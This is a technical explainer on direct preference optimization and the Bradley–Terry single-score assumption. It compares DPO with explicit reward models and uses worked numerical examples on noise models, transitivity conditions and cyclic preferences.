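# Direct preference optimization and the assumption of a single scoring function, compared with explicit reward models

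## From preference pairs to direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses in which someone has marked one response as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in fewer steps. In RLHF, developers first train a separate network to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO drops the scoring network and the reinforcement learning, and trains the language model directly on the pairs with an ordinary classification loss. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant.

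DPO's derivation assumes that a single function scores every response to a prompt, and that people's choices between two responses depend only on the difference between their scores. RLHF usually starts from the same assumption, but it trains a separate network to compute the score, while DPO computes it from the language model's probabilities. Researchers have blamed some of DPO's failures on this shared assumption and others on different steps of the derivation, so this section starts with the derivation.

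### Policies, pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. For a prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y, written π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training. In most pipelines, it is a pretrained model fine-tuned on written demonstrations of good answers.

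A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l. These comparisons are easier to get than numerical grades. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, one of the first applications of RLHF to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people for numerical grades and found that they struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Tests on synthetic tasks then showed that comparisons were almost as useful as grades.

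Comparisons are also noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that trained labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. A model of such data has to predict how often people will choose one response over another, since a fixed verdict would often be wrong.

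The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and Ernst Zermelo had studied in the 1920s. (Elo ratings in chess follow the same formula on a different scale.) It assumes a scoring function r(x, y) and sets

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability. A difference of zero gives one half, and a large positive difference gives a value close to one. The formula is equivalent to e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)), so the odds of a against b are e^(r(a) − r(b)).

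Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, ln 2 and ln 4. The exponentials of these rewards are 1, 2 and 4. Under the formula, people choose B over A with probability 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3, C over B with probability 4/(2 + 4) = 2/3, and C over A with probability 4/(1 + 4) = 4/5. The first two probabilities are equal because the reward rises by ln 2 both from A to B and from B to C. The derivation of DPO assumes this formula, even though it restricts which preferences people can have. For example, it rules out circular preferences, where people tend to prefer B to A, C to B and A to C.

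### The two stages of RLHF

In the first stage, developers fit an explicit reward model r_φ, a network with parameters φ that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The InstructGPT team built theirs from the fine-tuned language model by removing the final layer, the one that produces token probabilities, and training the network to output a single scalar. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so the data accumulated quickly. The loss on the pairs is

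L(r_φ) = −E[ log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)) ],

where E stands for the average over the dataset. The quantity inside the logarithm is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the choice a labeler actually made, so minimizing the loss means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. If labelers compare C with A many times and choose C in four cases out of five, the loss is smallest when r_φ(C) − r_φ(A) = ln 4, because σ(ln 4) = 4/5.

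The loss fixes only the difference between the rewards for C and A, so rewards of 0 and ln 4 fit exactly as well as 100 and 100 + ln 4. For convenience, the InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average, which doesn't affect the loss.

The second stage trains the policy. Its objective is to make

E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

as large as possible, where the responses y in the first term come from the policy π itself. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For a single prompt,

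KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. Because the average is over responses drawn from the trained policy π, the penalty is large when π often produces responses that the reference policy π_ref would rarely produce. It is infinite when π gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under π_ref. The weight of the penalty is β > 0.

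Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a few responses and to keep it in the region where the reward model is valid. A reward model learns from samples of the reference policy, so its scores far from those samples are little better than guesses. In their style experiments, labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, so the penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

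The three-response example shows the trade-off. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 1. If the policy is left unchanged, its average reward is 0.485 and its divergence is zero, so its total is 0.485. A policy that always answers with C gets the highest possible reward, ln 4 ≈ 1.386, but its divergence from the reference is ln 5 ≈ 1.609. Its total is therefore −0.223, which makes always giving the best response worse under this objective than not training the policy.

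Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot backpropagate gradients through the sampling step. Instead, they use reinforcement learning, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each iteration, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to avoid this loop, which requires holding several large models in memory at once and constantly sampling from the one being trained.

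### The best policy in closed form

Their way around it begins with a fact about the second-stage objective: if the policy may be any distribution whatever, the objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra produce it. Take a single prompt and a fixed reward r. Both terms are averages over responses from π, so they combine into one:

maximize E_π[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

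Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization:

minimize E_π[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ].

Since r/β is the same as log exp(r/β), it can move into the denominator of the first logarithm, which becomes π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). That expression is positive for every response but does not sum to one. Its sum is

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

which goes by the name of partition function. Dividing the expression by Z(x) gives a proper distribution,

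π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and after a correction for that division the quantity to minimize is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The first is smallest, at zero, when π and π* coincide. So π* is the optimal policy: take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the total is one.

In the example, multiplying 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by 1, 2 and 4 gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. These add up to Z = 1.9, and dividing each product by 1.9 gives the optimal policy.

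| Response | Reference policy | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal policy | Log-ratio of optimal to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5/19 ≈ 0.263 | −0.642 |
| B | 0.3 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | 0.6 | 6/19 ≈ 0.316 | 0.051 |
| C | 0.2 | ln 4 ≈ 1.386 | 0.8 | 8/19 ≈ 0.421 | 0.744 |

This policy has an average reward of 0.803 and a divergence of 0.161. Subtracting the divergence from the reward gives 0.642, or ln 1.9, which is the highest value any distribution can reach. With β = 0.5 the penalty is weaker, and the optimum moves further from the reference, to roughly (0.10, 0.24, 0.65). With β = 2 the optimum stays near it, at about (0.38, 0.32, 0.30).

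Ziegler and colleagues had already written down this formula in 2019, four years before the DPO paper. In a test where they knew the true reward, they sampled many continuations from the reference model, reweighted them by exp(r/β), and compared the result with what PPO had achieved. For policies further from the reference, this method needed more samples than they could practically draw. The optimal policy is easy to write down but hard to compute from a reward model, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could give.

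### From the policy back to the reward

Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula in the opposite direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The troublesome sum is still there, but it now stands alone in a term that depends on the prompt and is the same for every response. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference the term cancels:

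P(a preferred to b | x) = σ( β log( π*(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ) − β log( π*(b|x) / π_ref(b|x) ) ).

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model assigns to a given text, which the model can compute in one pass. The implicit reward of the policy π is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is positive for responses that are more probable under π than under the reference, and negative for those that are less probable.

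In the example, the ratios of optimal to reference probability are 10/19 for A, 20/19 for B and 40/19 for C. Their logarithms, in the last column of the table, are the original rewards 0, ln 2 and ln 4, each reduced by ln 1.9. Someone could work out what people prefer from the two columns of probabilities, without seeing the rewards. The ratio for B is twice the ratio for A, so people choose B over A with probability 2/3. The ratio for C is twice the ratio for B and four times the ratio for A, so people choose C over B with probability 2/3 and C over A with probability 4/5.

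Up to this point π* was the optimum for a reward that somebody already had. To get a training method, Rafailov and colleagues treat the policy as the unknown. They take a language model π_θ with adjustable parameters θ and look for the parameters under which its implicit reward best explains the recorded choices. The DPO loss is

L_DPO(π_θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ].

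The DPO loss is the same expression as the loss for the explicit reward model, with the implicit reward in place of r_φ. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes both as the same classification problem with different kinds of score. The explicit model's score is a single number that a network outputs at the end of a response, while DPO's is a sum of token log-probabilities. The DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this equivalence. Lambert thinks readers often miss it because the loss looks like only a recipe for training a policy.

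*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy when they fit the same data and RLHF's penalty has the same β. If r is the reward that best fits the data, that policy is π_ref exp(r/β), rescaled. The result holds for preferences pooled from people who disagree, and it does not require anyone's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If they do not, ideal versions of both methods still end up with the same imperfect score and the same policy.

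The DPO loss contains no separate KL term. The penalty enters only through β, which sets how much reward a given change in log-probability represents. To express odds of four to one for C over A, the policy has to raise the probability of C relative to A by a factor of 4^(1/β), compared with the reference. At β = 1 that factor is 4. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, it is 4^10, or about a million. For a text of ordinary length, the change per token is still small. If the winning response had 200 tokens and carried the whole change, each token would need to become about 7% more probable on average.

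Rafailov and colleagues recommend that developers sample two responses per prompt from the reference policy, have people label them, and minimize the loss on the resulting dataset. Many developers prefer to reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the winning responses and using the result as π_ref, so that the reference policy resembles the source of the data more closely. The loss for each pair depends on the log-probability of each response under both the reference policy and the policy being trained. The reference policy's log-probabilities never change, and Lambert points out that developers can save memory by computing them once before training begins. No step after the labeling involves sampling from the model.

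### What one training step changes

The gradient of the loss shows what happens to the policy on each pair. With r̂ for the implicit reward of the current policy, it is

∇L_DPO = −β E[ σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · ( ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ].

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket on the right raises the log-probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one. The factor in front of the bracket is a weight, which is the probability that the policy's implicit reward currently gives to the wrong choice. Pairs that the implicit reward orders correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect, and pairs that it orders wrongly have close to the full effect.

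At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 1/2. Suppose C wins four out of five comparisons with A in the data. There are then more pushes toward C than toward A, and the policy shifts toward C. Once it reaches the optimal policy of the example, the pairs that C won have weight 1/5 and the pairs that A won have weight 4/5. The total push toward C is then 4/5 × 1/5, which equals the total push toward A of 1/5 × 4/5, so the policy stops changing. Without the weights, the more numerous pairs that C won would keep pushing the policy toward C indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted version and found that it could make the language model degenerate.

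*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that the weight is constant across all tokens within a response. A comparison records which answer won but not which sentence decided it, so if a losing answer has nine sound sentences and one with a factual error, all ten get the same weight.

The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses. Lambert describes runs in which the probabilities of both responses fall but the margin still grows, because the losing response's probability falls further. Both probabilities could also fall in the example. If the dataset compares only A with B, every policy in which B is 1.2 times as probable as A fits the two-thirds preference perfectly, including one that gives C a probability of 98%.

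Nor does a good fit make the winning response the more probable one. The formula for the optimal policy implies

log( π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) ) = log( π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x) ) + ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) / β,

so a strong lean in the reference policy can outweigh the difference in reward. With β = 2 the optimal policy in the example gives A a probability of 0.38 and C only 0.30, although people choose C over A four times out of five. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build a larger claim on this observation. In their view the derivation of DPO silently assumes that the optimal policy ranks every preferred response above its rival, and DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives wherever that fails.

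The algebra does not support Yang and colleagues' objection. At β = 2, the ratio of optimal to reference probability is still twice as large for C as for A, so the implicit rewards differ by 2 ln 2 = ln 4, and the formula gives 4/5 as before. The derivation does not depend on which of the two probabilities is larger. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would produce the same inverted ranking in such a case. Their criticism is fair when applied to the objective that the two methods share, because with a poor reference policy and a large β, even perfect training can leave the worse answer more likely.

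### Which rewards a policy can represent

DPO only uses rewards of the form β log(π/π_ref), so in a sense it leaves some rewards out. The rewards 0, ln 2 and ln 4 from the example are not of this form for the given reference policy and β = 1, and the procedure returned them with ln 1.9 subtracted from each. Rafailov and colleagues show that omissions of this kind are harmless. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x), and then prove two lemmas.

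By Lemma 1, equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is because f(x) cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. The lemma also covers the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the formula from pairs to longer rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, each from the responses that remain. In the example, people would rank C first, B second and A third with probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, and adding ten to all three rewards would not change that probability.

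By Lemma 2, equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the terms π_ref exp(r/β) and their sum Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so their quotient, the optimal policy, doesn't change.

Labelers compare responses to the same prompt, so preference data don't determine the overall level of the rewards for that prompt, and the optimal policy doesn't depend on it. This holds for both explicit reward models and DPO. A response that scores 5 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 3 on another, because adding the same constant to all of one prompt's scores would fit the data equally well.

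DPO's form can represent every class of equivalent rewards (Theorem 1). If β is positive and the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, then for any reward r there is a policy π such that β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is equivalent to r. The optimal policy for r is one such π because, by the closed form above, r and the implicit reward differ by β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. The condition on the reference policy is needed because the log-ratio is undefined for a response of probability zero.

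Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each class contains exactly one reward in DPO's form. It is the one for which Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) equals 1, since only then is the reweighted reference policy a probability distribution without rescaling. The original rewards in the example give a sum of 1.9, and ln 1.9 is the only amount that can be subtracted from all of them to bring the sum to 1. The preference data don't determine the level of the rewards, but the requirement that a policy's probabilities add up to 1 does. An explicit reward model has no such requirement, so its users normalize it separately. The level does not affect the optimum, but Rafailov and colleagues argue that a badly chosen one makes the gradient estimates in reinforcement learning noisy and the training unstable.

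By Theorem 1, replacing the reward with a policy loses no generality, because every set of preferences that fits the Bradley–Terry formula has a policy that expresses it exactly. But the theorem allows that policy π to be any distribution, and the derivation of the optimum explicitly makes the same assumption, for a "general non-parametric policy class". Two adjustable numbers are enough to produce every possible policy in the three-response example, but the assumption is far larger for a real model. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues trained has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each prompt has about 10^470 possible hundred-token responses, and the model had 774 million parameters to assign their probabilities.

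Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call the unrestricted case tabular, meaning the policy is treated as a table with a separate entry for every prompt and response. They trace several of DPO's failures to the difference between that table and an actual network. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF produce the same policy only under similar conditions, namely that the reward model and the policy can represent the same scores and that the network can express the best policy.

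## What a single scoring function assumes

Those conditions concern what a network can express, whereas the Bradley–Terry formula, P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), is an assumption about people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, states it as a formal assumption and lists ways human preferences violate it.

### Four premises in one formula

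The formula combines four premises:

- Each response to a prompt has a single number.
- That number stays the same whichever response it competes with.
- It is the same for all judges, and in all circumstances that the prompt doesn't mention.
- The difference between two numbers becomes a probability through the logistic curve.

People can care about several qualities and still satisfy the formula. If a labeler marks each answer for accuracy and brevity and compares the totals, those totals are the scores. The formula can fail when the weights depend on the pair, for example when the labeler goes by accuracy if one answer contains an obvious error and by length if neither does. An answer then has no fixed total, and the labeler's preferences can become circular.

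The function r takes only the prompt and the response. The method assumes that other influences on a choice average out, such as who is judging, what instructions they received or which answer appeared first on the screen. A developer can relax this assumption by including the instructions or the labeler's identity in the prompt, because r can score the same response differently under different prompts. Swamy and colleagues say in a footnote that the Bradley–Terry model is not reasonable for data pooled from many raters, although they rely on it for most of their analysis.

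*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the assumption differently, listing transitivity as a separate premise. But transitivity follows from having scores at all, because if C scores higher than B and B higher than A, C scores higher than A. The guide also lists independence between pairs, which matters more for the loss than for the formula. The loss adds up the log-probabilities of the recorded choices as if each were an independent draw. A developer learns less about people in general from ten labels by one person with a strong taste for long answers than from ten labels by ten people, but the loss counts them equally.

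### Where the logistic curve comes from

A simple process produces the logistic curve. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the impression an object makes on a judge is a fixed value plus random noise that differs each time, and that the judge picks whichever object makes the strongest impression at that moment. Thurstone assumed that the noise follows a normal distribution. As Yellott (1977) recounts in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Holman and Marley later showed that noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, gives the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, state the same result for DPO's implicit reward.

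The proof converts noisy scores into waiting times. With Gumbel noise, the noisy score T of a response with score r falls below t with probability exp(−e^(r − t)). It follows that e^(−T) exceeds s with probability exp(−s·e^r), which is the distribution of the waiting time for an event that occurs at a rate of e^r. Since e^(−T) is smaller when T is larger, the response with the highest noisy score is the one whose event comes first. In the three-response example, the rates for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 4. Events of type C occur four times as often as events of type A, so C comes before A four times out of five, which matches σ(ln 4) = 4/5.

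The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the noise in the scores is independent between responses and equally large for all of them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a reward model that learns a distribution of scores for each response. The distribution can be narrow for one response and wide for another, or have two peaks where annotators disagree. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every response has Gumbel noise of the same shape.

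On this reading, the amount of noise sets the unit of the score, so a small improvement that everyone notices raises the score more than a big one that judges often miss. Amini and colleagues object that DPO therefore ignores how much better the winner is. Their variant requires the winner's implicit reward to exceed the loser's by an offset, which grows with the gap in a separate quality rating, such as a toxicity score. The loss then uses the probability that the winner's noisy score beats the loser's by more than the offset. For C against A with an offset of ln 2, that probability is σ(ln 4 − ln 2) = 2/3, compared with 4/5 without the offset.

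The exact curve is hard to test. Luce showed with a table in 1959 that Thurstone's normal noise gives almost the same predictions for pairs as the logistic curve. If people choose B over A and C over B two-thirds of the time, the logistic curve predicts that they choose C over A 80.0% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 80.6%. Telling the two apart would take roughly 20,000 comparisons of C with A. The curves differ more at the extremes. If both frequencies are 90%, people should choose A over C about once in 82 comparisons under the logistic curve and once in 193 under the normal one. DPO's derivation would work with either curve, because β log Z(x) cancels before the curve is applied.

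### Log-odds have to add up

The Bradley–Terry formula has a consequence that anyone can check without knowing the scores. The logarithm of the odds of a against b is the difference between their scores, and differences add up:

log-odds(C over A) = log-odds(C over B) + log-odds(B over A).

If people choose B over A two-thirds of the time and C over B two-thirds of the time, the odds are 2 to 1 in both cases. For a single set of scores to fit these choices, the odds of C over A must be 4 to 1, which means people choose C 80% of the time. If they chose C over A 70% or 90% of the time, no scores would fit all three rates.

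Conversely, if no choice is completely certain and the log-odds add up for every three responses to a prompt, a single set of scores can reproduce all the probabilities. One response gets a score of zero, and every other response gets its log-odds against that one.

The Luce Product Rule is another form of the same condition. The product of the probabilities around a cycle, P(C over B) × P(B over A) × P(A over C), has to equal the product in the opposite direction, P(B over C) × P(A over B) × P(C over A). Both products are 4/45 in the example. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* extends the rule to choices among more than two options and to datasets with gaps, where the equality has to hold for every cycle in the data.

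The assumption of a single scoring function becomes more restrictive as the number of responses grows. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and each pair could otherwise have any preference probability. Under the assumption, nine score differences determine all 45 probabilities. For a hundred responses, 99 differences determine 4,950 probabilities.

Many preference datasets can't be used to test this. If a developer collects two responses per prompt, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend, each prompt has only one pair, and some difference in scores can match any frequency with which labelers prefer one response to the other. A single labeler's ranking yields many pairs, but it can't contain a cycle. In their experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six pairs. They picked the winners with a sentiment classifier, so the labels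 came from a single score. A test needs at least three responses to the same prompt and many independent judgments of each pair.

Data can also fit the formula for reasons unrelated to anyone's judgment. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit is exact whenever winners and losers are drawn independently from two separate sources. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the source of winners to its probability under the source of losers. This result covers datasets in which developers pair answers from a good generator with answers from a bad one and mark the good generator's answer as the winner.

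Suppose every winner in the example were sampled from the optimal policy at β = 1 and every loser from the reference policy. C would then beat A (8/19 × 0.5) / (5/19 × 0.2) = 4 times as often as A beat C. The original scores would fit the data perfectly, although nobody had compared two responses. A good fit therefore shows that a single score can describe the data, but that score need not measure what people want.

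### Weaker kinds of consistency

Preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model can still satisfy weaker consistency conditions. Psychologists and economists distinguish two, called weak and strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose people choose B over A at least half the time and C over B at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that they also choose C over A at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that they choose C over A at least as often as they make the more frequent of the first two choices. If the first two frequencies are both 2/3, people must choose C over A at least 1/2 of the time under the weak condition, at least 2/3 under the strong condition, and exactly 4/5 under Bradley–Terry.

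| Share choosing C over A | Bradley–Terry | One score, some increasing curve | Strong stochastic transitivity | Weak stochastic transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.7 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.6 | no | no | no | yes |
| 0.4 | no | no | no | no |

If C is preferred to A with frequency 0.7, a single score could still explain all three frequencies, but only with a curve that flattens out faster than the logistic one. That curve would also have to fit every other pair. At 0.6, no increasing curve works, because the score difference between C and A is twice the difference between neighbors, and a larger difference can't produce a smaller probability. A score could still rank the responses correctly, with C first and A last, but it would get the frequencies wrong. At 0.4, the preferences form a cycle, so no score can rank the responses consistently with all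 three.

Sensible judges can violate the strong condition. Let A be an essay, B the same essay with one misspelling corrected, and C a different essay that people like as much as A. Labelers might choose B over A 95% of the time, because the misspelling is the only difference. If they split evenly between A and C, the Bradley–Terry model implies that they also choose B over C 95% of the time. But correcting one misspelling would change few people's minds about two different essays, so the real figure would probably stay close to 50%. The model is wrong because it treats the noise in A and B as independent. A reader who enjoys the argument in A will also enjoy it in B, so most of the noise cancels when the reader compares A with B, but none of it cancels when the reader compares either essay with C.

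### Choices among more than two responses

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula without assuming any noise. Under his choice axiom, published in 1959, when people pick one option from a set of any size, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. If someone picks tea over coffee by two to one, that ratio stays the same when milk is also offered. Each option therefore has a fixed positive weight, and people pick it with a probability proportional to that weight. Writing the weight as e^r gives the Bradley–Terry model for pairs and the Plackett–Luce model for rankings. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of the DPO loss for rankings from the Plackett–Luce model.

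The economist Gérard Debreu gave a counterexample in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Suppose a listener can choose a Debussy quartet or either of two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. The listener picks the quartet over either recording three times out of five and has no preference between the recordings. The weights are then 3, 2 and 2, so with all three on offer the axiom gives the quartet a probability of 3/7 and Beethoven 4/7. Beethoven becomes the favorite just because a second recording is available. It is more natural to expect that the listener still chooses Debussy three times out of five and otherwise picks one of the recordings at random.

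All three pairwise frequencies in this example fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so the failure appears only in choices among three options. Similarly, Yellott proved that several noise distributions give the same predictions as Gumbel noise for pairs, but only Gumbel noise agrees with Luce's axiom when the experiment includes choices among three options.

Yellott also found a condition that looks much weaker than the axiom but leads to it. If a person chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, or among k identical copies of each, it seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should be the same in both cases. Among models with independent noise, only the Gumbel model guarantees this. In Debreu's example, by contrast, only one option has a copy, and the axiom gives that option a larger total share.

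For DPO, the problem arises when a developer trains on whole rankings, since responses sampled from one model can be near-copies of each other. Suppose Debreu's listener ranks all three pieces by choosing the composer first, so the quartet comes first 60% of the time and last 40% of the time. If the developer splits the rankings into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, the best-fitting scores give the quartet the correct 60% chance against each recording. If the developer fits the Plackett–Luce loss to the whole rankings, the best-fitting scores give the quartet odds of √1.5 to 1 against each recording, or a 55% chance.

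### What "global" means

DPO assumes a global score, meaning that a response keeps the same score in every comparison for a given prompt. Lemma 1 implies that the level of this score isn't comparable between prompts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* points out that a Bradley–Terry reward model therefore offers no trustworthy threshold for an acceptable answer. The highest-scoring response to a prompt may still be bad if all the other responses were worse. Differences in score, however, are comparable between prompts. A gap of ln 2 means that people choose the higher-scoring response two-thirds of the time, whether the prompt asks for a poem or for tax advice.

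Swamy and colleagues use "global" in another sense, for a reward model that reads the complete response and then outputs a number. They call a reward model local if it adds up a policy's token log-probabilities. DPO's implicit reward adds these up relative to the reference policy, so in their terms DPO fits a local reward model.

DPO therefore assumes a global score and also fits a local reward model. The sum over tokens still gives each complete response one number, regardless of which response it is compared with. Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues covers such sums, so with an unrestricted policy the local form can express any preferences that a global reward model could. The distinction between local and global reward models concerns how a network computes the score and doesn't affect whether a single score can represent people's preferences.

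### What DPO needs the assumption for

A developer can minimize the DPO loss on any set of labeled pairs, including pairs with circular preferences or random labels. The result is always a policy, and every policy defines an implicit reward, so DPO produces a score even when no single scoring function fits people's preferences. The assumption that such a function exists is needed only to guarantee that the score predicts people's choices correctly.

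Pukdee and colleagues make the guarantee precise for the Bradley–Terry loss. Apart from a constant, the loss is an average of KL divergences between people's actual choice probabilities and those the scores imply, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If the model can express a score that fits the preferences exactly, minimizing the loss brings every divergence to zero and recovers the true probability for every pair in the data. If no score fits, minimizing the loss gives a compromise that depends on which pairs the developer collected.

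The case in the table where people choose C over A only 60% of the time shows how large this effect can be. The true frequencies in that case are 2/3, 2/3 and 0.6. With unlimited data, the loss has a single best fit for each mix of comparisons.

| Comparisons of C with A, relative to each other pair | Predicted: B over A, C over B | Predicted: C over A | Score difference between C and A |
|---|---|---|---|
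| None | 0.667 | 0.800 | 1.386 |
| Equally many | 0.591 | 0.676 | 0.735 |
| Ten times as many | 0.556 | 0.611 | 0.452 |

With equal numbers, the gap between fitted scores is largest for C and A, the pair on which people are most divided. At β = 1, the optimal policy raises the probability of C relative to A by a factor of 4, 2.1 or 1.6, depending on the mix. People's preferences are the same in every row. If those preferences followed a single score, all three datasets would lead to the same policy, because each connects all three responses through a chain of comparisons.

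An explicit reward model trained with the same loss on the same pairs would end up with the same compromises if it could express the same scores. Training one therefore won't help a developer who suspects that no single scoring function fits the preferences. The alternative is a general preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the choice directly.

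## Preferences that no score can express

A general preference model takes more work to use than a score, so it is worth having only if how people judge a response depends on what it is compared with. The clearest case is a cycle in which people choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, which no set of scores can reproduce.

### How one judge can produce a cycle

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky described a simple rule that leads to cycles. A judge goes by the more important quality unless the options are close on it, and then goes by another. For example, a labeler might pick the answer with fewer errors, but pick the shorter one if the answers differ by only one error.

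| Response | Errors | Words |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 100 |
| b | 1 | 200 |
| c | 0 | 300 |

The labeler picks a over b because a is shorter and has only one more error, and picks b over c for the same reason. But a has two more errors than c, so the labeler picks c over a. Each choice is reasonable on its own, yet no fixed trade-off between errors and words can produce all three. If saving 100 words makes up for one error, then saving 200 makes up for two, and the labeler should pick a over c.

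If the labeler also slips one time in ten, each of the three preferences holds 90% of the time.

### What DPO does with a cycle

Suppose the reference policy gives a, b and c equal probability, β = 1, and the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair. Every response wins 90% of its comparisons with one rival and 10% with the other, so each wins half overall. The best-fitting scores are therefore all equal, and DPO returns the reference policy. The average loss stays at its starting value of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, although a model that correctly predicted the three frequencies would reach 0.325. The developer couldn't distinguish this labeler from one who chose at random by looking at the loss alone.

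Now suppose the dataset has twice as many comparisons of a with b as of either other pair. The best-fitting scores make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. The extra comparisons add mostly wins for a and losses for b.

| Response | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 63% | 0.33 | 0.447 | 0.963 |
| c | 50% | 0 | 0.322 | 0.036 |
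| b | 37% | −0.33 | 0.231 | 0.001 |

The policy ranks a above c and c above b, although the labeler picks c over a 90% of the time and b over c just as often. Doubling the comparisons of b with c would have put b on top, and doubling those of c with a would have put c on top. An explicit reward model fitted to the same data assigns the same scores.

The result is worse if the developer never compares c with a. The scores ln 9, 0 and −ln 9 for a, b and c then fit the data perfectly, and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.325. The fitted model predicts that the labeler picks a over c 81 times in 82. The labeler actually does so one time in ten, and the developer can't detect the mistake from the data.

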